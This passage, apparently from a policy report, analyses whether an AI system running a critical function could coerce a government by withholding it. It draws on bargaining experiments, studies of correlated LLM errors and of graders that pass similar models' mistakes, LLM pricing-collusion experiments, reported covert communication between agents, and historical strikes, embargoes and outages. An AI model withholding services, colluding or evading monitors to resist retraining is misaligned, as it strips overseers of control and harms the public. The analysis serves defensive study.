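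Later experimenters simplified the design. Any two linked people can divide 24 points if they agree on a split, but each person can make only one deal per round. Two people alone tend to settle on 12 each. If the minister is one of them and a second supplier appears, she is in Ann's position in the glove game, because one of the two suppliers must get nothing. In laboratory networks of this shape, the person in the middle gets almost all of the points.

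If the second supplier has another customer, four people stand in a line: the controller, the minister, the second supplier and the other customer. Nobody has to be left out any more. Let *x* be the amount that the minister and the second supplier, who stand in the middle, each get from the partner at their own end. The minister can lure the second supplier away only by matching the *x* it already gets, which would leave her 24 − *x*. Dealing with the controller therefore gains her *x* − (24 − *x*) over her next-best option. The controller gains 24 − *x*, because it has nobody else to deal with. If the two split the benefit evenly, these amounts are equal and *x* is 16. In experiments, players in the middle of such a line have usually got a little over half.

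So one alternative partner can raise the minister's share from half to nearly everything, but one rival claim on that partner removes most of the advantage. A backup supplier that is already serving someone else is worth much less than an idle one, and the same logic applies to providers running close to full capacity.

The form of the exchange matters too. *Network exchange theory*, the main approach to these experiments, concentrates on structure, but Neuhofer's survey of the field, *Social Exchange Networks*, also describes a social-psychological approach that emphasises reciprocity, emotion and cohesion. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* tested whether people use the power that alternatives give them less when they trade favours without agreed terms than when they negotiate binding deals. The results supported the logic of the underlying theory and some of its specific predictions.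 A threat with a deadline is very different from a trade in favours, so goodwill built up over years of service would probably restrain a controller very little.

In these games, players bargain over how to divide a gain. A player who fails to reach a deal earns nothing that round, but a city that refuses a demand loses a service it already has and cannot easily do without. So although the games are good evidence that alternatives shift bargaining power, they are weak evidence of how people respond to threats.

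### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

A second supplier that runs another AI model protects the minister only if the two models do not fail together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, against a third for random picking. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random picking.

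Buying from different companies did less to prevent shared errors than a customer might hope. The researchers' regression on the Helm data implies that two models from rival developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 62% for two models of average accuracy from the same developer. On the Hugging Face list of models whose weights anyone can download, a shared developer and a shared base architecture each raised this rate by about seven percentage points, a larger effect than accuracy had.

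A model sold by Google and another sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. A regulator who counted brands would have counted two providers, but a simple test of their answers would have given reason to doubt that they were independent.

The researchers also simulated twenty firms that each chose a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. In the simulation, around 20% had none. Some of that gap is appropriate, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly at every firm. Still, adding firms improved applicants' chances of getting an interview far less than it would have if the rankings had been independent.

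The share of matching wrong answers does not tell an operator how often two models will be wrong together, which matters more for a fallback. An older measure called *error consistency* does. Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they succeed or fail together 82% of the time. If they actually do so 90% of the time, the measure is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

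(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Both are then wrong on 5% of questions, five times the 1% that an operator would plan for if they assumed independent errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using a different internal architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

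If a controller quietly degraded a model's work, an operator might try to detect it by having a second model check the output. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each graded model's accuracy (the remaining correlations ran from 0.35 to 0.65). A checker that makes similar mistakes to the system it checks is likely to pass bad work.

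Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from tasks such as scheduling power stations. A tempting wrong option will also lead independent models to the same mistake, so comparing them with random picking overstates how closely their errors are linked. If models have continued to become more alike as they become more capable, today's much more capable models are more alike than those tested, but these data cannot confirm it. Shared mistakes on chemistry questions do not mean that two services will go down at the same time, but they are evidence against assuming that providers with different owners fail independently.

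### Whether rival models act together

A shared flaw does not give rival providers a shared aim, so they would also have to coordinate to withhold a function the way a single controller could. The closest laboratory evidence is about prices. Cartel members withhold service in a mild way by selling less in order to charge more.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in which two language-model agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its owner's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. It could see past prices but could not send its rival a message. Sellers competing without colluding would charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. GPT-4 agents completed 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions and settled above the competitive price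 under both. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival sells more. Under the profit-focused instructions, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn.

To test why, the researchers then rewound the games to an earlier round, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let play resume. Prices rose, so what the agents wrote about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

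An agent that could profit now by undercutting a rival may still keep its price high to protect its later profits. Suppose that each seller earns 28 a round while both keep prices high, that a seller who undercuts earns 35 for one round, and that both earn 22 in every round afterwards. Keeping the price high pays only if a seller values next round's profit at 54% or more of this round's. If the rival has only a 50% chance of noticing the undercutting, the threshold rises to 70%. If the rival can never notice, undercutting pays more however much the seller values future profit.

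Rival AI systems that jointly withheld a function would face the same temptation, because the first to resume service could set its own terms. By this reasoning, a government could undermine a joint refusal by secretly buying service from one of the providers. A price cartel also benefits every member, whereas a model's competitors would have no reason to join a demand to cancel its retraining unless they shared its aim or expected help in return.

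*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such coordination survives differences between the sellers. It used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in a similar market and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Two patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level, which by the paper's demand formula reduced the total quantity they sold by about 13%.

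Some differences between the agents greatly weakened coordination. Pairing a patient agent with one told to care only about the current round cut the price increase to 10%, and withholding the rival's past prices from one agent cut it to 7%. Against an older kind of pricing software that learns by trial and error, the language model never reached a stable arrangement. A difference in model size had little effect. A large model paired with one less than half its size kept prices up 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

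The number of sellers also mattered, though less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Because more sellers compete harder, the same demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, if nothing else in the market changes.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number |
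|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but by this measure their prices did not fall to the fully competitive level either. Going from two sellers to three made customers worse off on both measures, so licensing a third provider of the same model might not have broken up collusion.

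Other experiments suggest that these figures understate what models can do. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that started with unsteady prices colluded more reliably after an automated process rewrote their instructions, and they kept doing so in markets with different demand. Agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) sold several products and divided the market among themselves. This is worrying apart from its effect on prices, because a function with several nominal providers could end up with one supplier for each group of customers. Allowing the agents to talk seems to make coordination easier still. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by Andon Labs, which runs simulated businesses with AI models in charge. In the test, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents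 and later noted privately that the coordination had worked.

Testing the minister's question, whether providers built on models from *different* developers would act together, needs a different experimental design. Fish and colleagues varied the instructions between the two sellers but kept the model the same. Keppo and colleagues varied patience, data, algorithm and size, but did not pair language models from different developers. Fish and colleagues do report that models in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series also tend to overcharge, to varying degrees. A shared tendency could make it easier for such models to recognise each other's signals, but it does not show that they would. In all of these games, the agents coordinated over the ordinary business goal their owners had given them, and none had a secret aim against people.

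*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that Redwood Research and the independent evaluator METR had found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. Because one developer built all the agents, this is better evidence that many agents from one company can act as a single controller than that agents from rival companies would join them.

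## Historical cases of withheld power, money and materials

Governments have lost services that people's lives depended on when strikers, foreign states or enemy air forces tried to withhold a single function. Volunteers in laboratory experiments faced no such loss. The historical cases test the chokepoint argument's claims that nobody can replace the function in time and that people who face its loss will comply.

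### Electricity in Ulster, 1974

In January 1974 a new Executive took office in Northern Ireland, with Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists sharing power. Many unionists rejected it, along with a planned Council of Ireland that would give the Irish Republic a voice in the north. The Ulster Workers' Council, a new loyalist group, demanded fresh elections and called a general strike from 15 May.

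Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* reports that the response was poor on the first morning of the fourteen-day strike, and many people went to work. But the strikers had enough power workers on their side to cut electricity for four hours at a time around the region, and factories sent home the people who had turned up. Rolls Royce and ICI were among the firms that had closed by lunchtime, according to the Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers’ Council strike*. So a strike with patchy support was able to stop people who opposed it from working. By the sixth day the power stations were producing about a third of their normal output.

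The state looked for a substitute but found none. On the fourth day, members of the Executive learned that the Army could not run the power stations on its own. Managers and technicians at the stations mostly opposed the strike, but output still fell. Roadblocks and intimidation kept other workers at home, and new barricades often replaced those that soldiers cleared.

The strikers also limited the harm by publishing a list of essential services, issuing permits for petrol and agreeing with the electricity service to avoid a total shutdown at Ballylumford power station. On the thirteenth day the Army took over 21 petrol stations to supply essential users and soften the effects of a shutdown. The Council retaliated by withdrawing its help with all essential services, including bread and milk, and announced that Ballylumford would close at midnight.

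Brian Faulkner, the head of the Executive, and his unionist colleagues resigned the next day. The strikers' main target never complied. Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible, refused throughout to negotiate with the strikers or even meet them, which is why Faulkner resigned. On the eighth day the Executive had offered to postpone parts of the agreement until 1977, but the strikers turned that down. London took back direct control instead of holding the immediate elections they had asked for. The strikers still got rid of the government they objected to, because their pressure broke up the devolved coalition.

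It is hard to say how much of this was achieved by withholding electricity alone. Loyalist paramilitaries enforced the strike, car bombs later attributed to loyalists killed 33 people in Dublin and Monaghan on its third day, and a large part of the Protestant population sympathised with it. The February general election had already gone heavily against power-sharing. An AI system that withheld electricity would have no roadblocks to enforce a stoppage and probably no comparable public support.

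### Coal and the British power stations

British miners used coal as leverage in three disputes over thirteen years. They won the first two and lost the third, though coal still supplied over 80% of Britain's electricity in the early 1980s.

In 1972 British miners struck over pay for seven weeks. Stopping the pits would not have been enough, because power stations held coal and some could burn oil, so the miners picketed power stations and depots to keep fuel from moving. Workers at Hackney power station in London shut it down in protest when three oil tankers arrived, and Barking power station was reported to have eight days' coal left and to be sending nothing to the grid. According to the socialist website Counterfire, which is sympathetic to the miners, 12 power stations had closed and 1.4 million people were out of work towards the end of the strike. Edward Heath's government gave way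 and granted a large pay rise.

The second dispute began with an overtime ban in late 1973, just after the Yom Kippur War had driven up the price of oil, the obvious substitute for coal. Heath put much of industry on a three-day week to save electricity, which let the government hold out longer but caused severe and visible disruption. He then called an election for February 1974 on the question of who governed Britain, and lost. The new Labour government settled with the miners.

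The Conservatives prepared for a third confrontation with the miners. Saville (1985), a left-wing historian, recounts a plan drawn up by a party group under Nicholas Ridley. It called for the largest possible coal stocks, particularly at power stations, as well as arrangements to import coal, non-union lorry drivers to move it, and stations that could burn either coal or oil. Larger stocks lengthen the time to harm, and the other measures shorten the time to substitute. The use of non-union drivers was a response to the pickets of 1972. Ledger and Sallis, who write from inside the Central Electricity Generating Board, also trace the board's preparations to its experience of that picketing.

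David Metz, who was a civil servant in the Department of Energy at the time, writes in History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* that in the summers of 1981 to 1983 the board moved surplus coal from the pitheads, where a strike would trap it, to the power stations. The strike over pit closures began in March 1984 and lasted 51 weeks. At its start the stations held 23 million tonnes, which officials thought would last about six months without new deliveries if oil and nuclear stations ran as hard as possible. But they would have had to start rationing well before the coal ran out, and the miners could watch the piles shrink, so the government's position would have been strong for only about three months.

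The difference came from miners who kept working. The union held no national ballot, and in Nottinghamshire, where there was a local one, 73% voted against striking. Some 60 of the 170 pits were still working to some degree at the end of March. If a stock of 23 million tonnes lasts 26 weeks, the stations are drawing it down by about 0.88 million tonnes a week, and deliveries stretch it as follows:

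weeks until empty = 23 / (0.88 − weekly deliveries in millions of tonnes)

| Weekly deliveries | Share of the need | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26 weeks |
| 300,000 tonnes (early April) | 34% | 40 weeks |
| 450,000 tonnes (end of May) | 51% | 53 weeks |
| 650,000 tonnes (September) | 74% | 100 weeks |

These figures are rough, because stations burn less in summer and more in winter, but they explain why a strike that closed most of the pits still failed. Suppliers who could meet only half of the need doubled the time before the strike could cause harm. Oil met much of the remaining need. It provided 44% of public electricity supply between April and December 1984, measured by fuel used, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1985). The board met record demand in January 1985 without power cuts, and the miners went back in March without a settlement.

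Metz thinks the government was lucky. If the strike had been solid and had begun in autumn, he finds it hard to see what could have stopped the miners from winning. That is one official's judgement about events that did not happen, but the arithmetic supports him. Years of stockpiling let the board hold out for about half a year, and the independent providers covered the rest. The strike is good evidence for the broad-control argument, but those providers mattered only because the board also had coal in stock while their output built up.

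### Banks that closed and dollars that stopped

In Ireland, pay disputes closed the main commercial banks for long periods in 1966, 1970 and 1976. The longest closure began on 1 May 1970. The banks reopened on 17 November and took until February 1971 to work through the backlog. They had 640 branches and about 60% of deposits, and without them there was no general way to settle cheques between the payer's bank and the payee's.

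People went on writing cheques anyway. A shopkeeper who took one was lending money to the customer until the banks reopened, and nobody knew when that would be. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016), which draws on the Bank of England's archive, reports that an estimated ten million cheques, worth over £3,000 million, changed hands without settlement. Publicans did well as bankers because they knew which of their regulars could pay. Shops with spare cash exchanged it for cheques from firms that needed to pay wages.

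Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, lists other substitutes. Smaller banks and the Post Office Savings Bank stayed open, and deposits at the smaller banks rose by 70%. Some firms banked in Northern Ireland. British pounds in circulation, which the Irish accepted at par, rose from about £5 million to £40 million. The public had also expected the closure and withdrawn cash beforehand. Few manufacturers had to cut imports, and Irish industry's main confederation heard of no firm that stopped production because of the dispute.

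The economy managed less well without banks than popular accounts of the episode suggest. Norman and Zimmerman quote a builder with ten workers who would have hired thirty, and who spent half of each week looking for cash to pay the ten. In a central bank survey, 60% of firms had moved staff onto makeshift financial arrangements. Norman and Zimmerman read the main study of retail sales, by Antoin Murphy in 1978, as finding no harm in 1970, while Krueger reads it as finding significant harm in two months out of seven.

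Krueger's main point is that the arrangement was running out of time. Let *W* be the cheques a business has written since the closure began, *R* the cheques it has received, *f* the fraction of those that will bounce, and *B* its buffer of frozen deposits, cash and overdraft. It can meet its obligations on reopening day only if

(1 − *f*)*R* + *B* ≥ *W*

The buffer stays fixed while *R* and *W* grow every week. A shop that writes and receives equal amounts, with a buffer worth two weeks of turnover, can last 40 weeks if 5% of cheques bounce, but only 20 if 10% do. The banks were closed for more than 28 weeks. The failures would also be linked. In Krueger's example, a plumber's employees depend on his pay cheques, which in turn depend on whether his customers' cheques are good. By the end, about 60% of retailers in the survey either were unsure whether they would go on taking cheques or would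 have done so only for a limited time. When the banks closed again in 1976, one publican put up a banner refusing to cash cheques.

The shorter closure of 1966 did more measurable damage than its reputation suggests. *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) cites two official and academic forecasts, made before the strike, of 3.5 to 3.8% economic growth that year. The economy grew by 0.8%. The paper estimates that output was 3.2% below trend in the quarter when the banks shut, though other shocks, including a British seamen's strike, may account for some of the shortfall. Across 45 industries, holding ten percentage points more stock of materials and goods relative to output was associated with about 1% more production. The paper does not present this as proof of cause, but stocks would be expected to help in that way, as they did at the power stations.

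In both closures the bank staff were trying to get money from their employers, not to coerce a government, and the harm fell largely on people who could not grant their demands. In 1966 the staff asked for 22% more for new entrants and settled for at least 7.5% for everyone, with another 3.5% the following year. In Northern Ireland the regional government stepped in and the strike ended within a month. In the Republic the government refused to override the negotiations and the banks stayed shut for three months, which a government can allow when the public can improvise.

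In 1988 the United States cut off dollars to Panama to put pressure on its government. Panama uses the dollar as its everyday currency and cannot print it. In February, after American prosecutors indicted General Manuel Noriega for drug trafficking, Panama's president tried to dismiss him and lost his own post. The United States then helped the ousted president freeze Panamanian state funds in American banks, and from April it banned payments to Noriega's government. Panama's banks closed on 3 March after a run on deposits. Customers had to wait more than nine weeks to withdraw a quarter of their current accounts and $50 of their savings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

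Noriega stayed in power despite severe damage to Panama's economy. GAO (1989), the auditing arm of the US Congress, estimated that the economy shrank by 20% in 1988 and found that unemployment had doubled to 23%. ECLAC, the UN commission for Latin America, estimated in *Panama* (1988) that output per head fell by 19% and investment by 60%.

The National Intelligence Council's *Economic Actions Against Panama*, a secret memorandum from September 1988, describes how Manuel Noriega held on to power under American sanctions. The sanctions had cut his government's monthly revenue by a quarter, and the wider slump had brought the total fall to about half. He stopped paying foreign creditors, cut hours and delayed salaries, but soldiers, whose support he needed, had not missed a paycheck. His government also issued cheques in various denominations and declined to cash some of them. As in Ireland,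 people used the cheques as money, at full value, because they expected them to be good later. Businessmen who had backed the opposition were running out of money before he was.

American intelligence agencies saw two weak points in the Panamanian government's cheque scheme. People would discount the cheques if the government printed too many, and the scheme needed foreign banks that would clear them. Washington did not exploit the more obvious weakness, the dependence on foreign banks. Witt (1990), in *Economic Sanctions Against the Republic of Panama*, a study by an American colonel, notes that Washington never blocked transfers of dollars between banks, and estimates that exemptions and evasion weakened the sanctions by perhaps half. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, likewise describe measures that Washington imposed step by step and then loosened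 to spare the Panamanian economy.

So Panama does not show what a complete cut-off would do. Witt nevertheless thinks sanctions were the wrong tool from the start, because Noriega's income came largely from drugs and graft and the suffering of other Panamanians did not move him. Giving in also meant giving up power, and in May 1988 he refused when American negotiators offered to drop the charges if he left. He fell only when American troops invaded in December 1989.

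### Ball bearings and oil

The Allied bombing of German industry shows how quickly an economy under extreme pressure can replace something supposedly indispensable. It cannot show when people comply with coercion, because the bombing came with no offer to restore anything in return for a concession.

In 1943 American planners targeted Germany's ball-bearing industry because it was small and other industries depended on it. Every aircraft, tank and machine tool needed bearings, and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's output. The Americans bombed it on 17 August and again on 14 October, when they lost 60 of about 290 bombers. Bearing output fell sharply, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey, set up by the American government to study the results, found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production. German firms drew on stocks, redesigned machines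 to use fewer or simpler bearings, bought from Sweden and moved production to dispersed sites.

Albert Speer, the armaments minister, drew a different lesson in his memoirs. He believed repeated attacks on all the bearing plants at once would have stopped arms production within about four months. The losses over Schweinfurt made the Americans suspend deep raids for months, and the Germans used the pause. If Speer was right, bearings were a chokepoint that the Allies never held completely or for long enough. A defeated minister's guess is weak evidence, but it fits the time condition, since destroying part of an industry once gives the other side a chance to substitute.

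Bombing oil production had a different result, though not at first. A raid on the Romanian refineries at Ploiești in August 1943 achieved little despite heavy losses, because the refineries had idle capacity to bring into use. From May 1944 the Allies repeatedly attacked the plants that made synthetic fuel from coal. According to the Survey, these plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Production of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany put a very large workforce onto repairs, but the Allies bombed the plants again when they were about to restart. The Leuna works was attacked 22 times and averaged 9% of its capacity from the first attack onwards. Aircraft stood without fuel, and pilots went into combat with less training.

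In the early 1960s the economist Mancur Olson argued from these campaigns that planners had been wrong to look for small, indispensable industries, because small industries are easy to replace. A country that loses 1% of its industrial capacity can move 1% of its labour and machinery to rebuild it or to make a substitute. It cannot do that with an industry that takes up a tenth of its resources. Olson also argued that only some uses of any commodity are essential, and that people give up the others first. His book *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) makes the same case about British food in three wars. Britain depended on imported grain, but blockades did not starve it, because farmers ploughed up pasture and people ate less meat and more bread.

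Olson's argument is a strong reply to the claim that something is a chokepoint because everything depends on it. But it assumes there is time to find a replacement. Moving 1% of a workforce into making bearings takes months, which the German economy had. If someone withheld the scheduling of a power grid, there would be only hours to replace it, and in that time a small function is no easier to replace than a large one.

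### China's rare earths, 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are seventeen metals used in strong magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and phones. In 2010 China mined more than nine tenths of the world's supply. On 7 September that year a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the trawler's captain. About two weeks later traders reported that shipments of rare earths from China to Japan had stopped. On 24 September Japanese prosecutors announced the captain's release.

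The evidence that China's reported 2010 embargo on rare earth exports to Japan worked as coercion within days is weaker than it first appears. China denied any embargo, had already cut its export quotas for all countries in July, and applied other pressure at the same time, including detaining four Japanese citizens. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later examined Japanese import data and found no uniform drop. Magnet makers also held stocks, so their factories were in no immediate danger. If the threat did move Japanese officials, it was because of what they feared might happen, not because of an actual shortage.

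Japan spent the following years reducing its dependence on China. It financed the Australian miner Lynas, recycled more and designed magnets that needed less of the scarcest metals, and China's share of its rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's export quotas in 2014, and China dropped them. China used its leverage once, for a very small demand, and Japan then worked to remove that leverage but only partly succeeded in fifteen years.

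China's export controls of 2025 had a stronger effect. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week in May. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up licences and that the United States would lift recent restrictions on exports such as chip-design software and jet engines. In October China announced much wider rules, which covered foreign products that contained traces of its metals, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month the two presidents agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklists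 to the subsidiaries of listed firms.

China therefore got the United States to reverse particular measures, most of them recent, but not to give way on trade or technology in general. It could do so because factories had enough magnets for only weeks or months, while the American magnet plant that the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to back was not due to open until 2028. China also has a great deal to lose from a lasting break, which limits how far its officials want to push.

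The April licences remained in force under the truce, so Chinese officials still decided which foreign firms got heavy rare earths and how quickly. In January 2026 China again used export controls against Japan, banning exports of goods with military uses that might strengthen Japan's armed forces. Two months earlier Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said that an attack on Taiwan might threaten Japan's survival, and she had refused to retract the statement. By January the Australian supplier was producing some heavy rare earths, a source Japan had lacked in 2010, and Beijing was demanding a retraction that a Japanese leader could hardly give.

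### What separated success from failure

| Dispute | Could anyone replace the function in time? | What compliance would cost the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster, 1974 | No | London, a regional government; unionist ministers, their offices | Executive fell on day 14 |
| British miners, 1972 | No, pickets held up coal and oil | A pay rise | Miners won |
| British miners, 1973–74 | Only by rationing | A pay rise and loss of face | Government lost an election, successor paid |
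| British miners, 1984–85 | Yes | Control over pit closures | Miners lost |
| Panama, 1988–89 | Partly | Noriega's power | He refused until the invasion |
| China and Japan, 2010 | Not for years, but stocks were in hand | One prisoner | Japan released him, cause unclear |
| China and United States, 2025 | Not for years | Recent export controls and some tariffs | Washington eased them |

The two clear failures happened for different reasons. The miners of 1984 could not make refusal damaging because the electricity supply continued, so *L* was small in the compliance condition from the economic models. The United States did make refusal damaging for Panama, but the person who had to decide bore little of the damage and faced ruin if he complied, so *D* was large.

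Who bears the loss matters as much as its size. British voters endured blackouts in 1972 and could punish Heath at the polls, whereas Noriega annulled the May 1989 election after Panamanians voted against him. An elected minister's position is closer to Heath's, so a blackout would quickly put her under political pressure, making her more exposed to service denial than a dictator would be.

Controlling the main supply was never enough on its own. Each successful controller either blocked the substitutes or chose a moment when they were scarce, as the miners did after the oil shock. Pickets stopped oil tankers, and loyalists put barricades back up. The 1984 miners' strike failed partly because the union could not close the Nottinghamshire pits. An AI system that runs one function through software would usually be less able to block substitutes, unless it also ran the systems that dispatch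 fuel, schedule staff or hold the manuals.

### How often states succeed

Seven disputes are too few to estimate a success rate. Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 2000 and scored 204 outcomes, because some cases had several goals. Each outcome received up to four points for how far the sender got what it wanted and up to four for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success, so a success can mean that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the sender only partly achieved.

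| Goal of the sanctions | Success rate | Average cost to target, successes | Average cost to target, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 51% | 2.6% of output | 1.1% |
| Change of regime | 31% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 21% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Weakening military power | 31% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Other major change | 30% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| All | 34% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

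(The costs leave out the sanctions on Iraq after 1990, which were extreme.)

Small demands succeed more often than large ones, as the condition *D* < *aL* implies. Sanctions that cost the target more also succeed more often for most goals, although Noriega stayed in power after Panama lost about a fifth of its economy. Sanctions succeeded 47% of the time against democracies and 28% against autocracies. Countries on cordial terms with the sender gave in 46% of the time, and antagonists 19%. Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that allies worry less that a concession will weaken them in later conflicts. People facing an AI system that had just revealed hostile aims would expect later conflicts. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4, so Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to impose the full cost at once, before the target can adapt.

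The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the cases in an earlier edition and accepted only about 5% as successes, because he thought military force or other causes explained most of the rest. The gap between 5% and 34% comes mostly from disagreement about how much credit to give sanctions when several pressures act together. Ulster raises the same difficulty.

Both figures may be too low for threats, since a list of imposed sanctions omits targets that gave in beforehand. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* reports that the threat of further damage is often more powerful than the damage itself, because targets evade sanctions and redirect their trade once the sanctions are in place. The dataset in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) also covers threats. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* uses those data and finds that threats work much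 better the more the sanctions would cost the target. That favours a controller of a function people cannot do without, provided they believe the threat.

### How far the cases carry over

Few of these cases closely resemble the minister's. Sanctions reduced their targets' output by a few per cent over years, and nothing in the datasets is comparable to losing a power grid by six o'clock. The strikes come nearer in speed, but people remember the ones that brought down governments or failed spectacularly. Many stoppages that ended in quiet compromise left no such record, and neither did threats that nobody carried out. The table of disputes therefore cannot support a success rate, and any conclusions it supports about causes rest on comparing cases that were alike in most respects, above all the three miners' disputes.

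Human strikers also had advantages that an AI system would lack at the outset. They had families, sympathisers and votes, and the loyalists had guns. But strikers run out of money. The miners of 1984 gave up after a year without wages, and a government could plan on outlasting them. An AI system needs only power and computers, which people control, so they can outlast it only if they can switch it off and do without it.

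The strikers in Northern Ireland wanted their jobs back. People began returning to work on 29 May 1974, the day after the Executive fell, and the same crews restarted the power stations. Britain's electricity board could run old oil-fired stations hard in 1984 because it still employed people who knew how. If an operator has handed a function to an AI system and let its engineers go, neither side in a dispute has a crew to run it.

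## Outages, ransom demands and withdrawn AI models

Software can stop working for millions of customers within minutes, whereas a strike or an embargo usually takes days or weeks to do damage. In recent years, engineers' mistakes, criminals seeking money and a government order have all shut down software services. These shutdowns are the closest available evidence of how fast customers can replace a digital service that one provider runs.

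### Failures that the owners repaired

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency call centres. Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

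CrowdStrike had more than 97% of its customers' Windows machines back online within a week, but its customers recovered at very different speeds. American Airlines was flying close to its normal schedule by the next day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because the program that matches crews to aircraft, which had nothing to do with security, could not catch up with all the changes. Delta blamed CrowdStrike for losses of about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that Delta had turned down its offers of help.

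Three large cloud firms, which run other companies' software and carry their internet traffic, had outages within a month in late 2025. On 20 October an automated system at Amazon Web Services left the internet address of a database service in Virginia blank. The system could not correct the error, so engineers fixed it by hand, and the last of the resulting faults cleared about fourteen and a half hours after the first. Payment apps, games, British banks and the UK tax authority lost some service. On 29 October a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure for about eight hours. On 18 November an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and full recovery took nearly six hours.

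Two of these failures also made it harder for customers to leave. Microsoft stopped customers from changing their own settings while it reversed the faulty change. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to the control panel they needed to send their traffic elsewhere. A plan to switch providers is much less useful if it depends on the failed provider's systems.

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes another run of failures, during one week in November 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the longest nationwide halt to departures since the attacks of September 2001, Microsoft's Outlook email failed, JPMorgan Chase customers struggled to use their accounts, and United Airlines briefly held its flights. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions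 with other banks. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, which together overwhelmed its servers as they tried to recover.

The experts Walker consulted saw no sign of hacking and little that connected the incidents, though people online had quickly blamed AI agents. Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, received nearly six million American reports that week, the most in a year, but the preceding thirty days had brought three major outages, fewer than the typical five. AI may have contributed indirectly, because AI models now find security flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to update old software, and hurried updates cause failures. That would be a weak common cause among organisations that share no supplier.

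A minister who received a demand during such a week would struggle to tell whether the sender was causing the failures or taking credit for accidents. She might give in to a bluff or dismiss a real threat.

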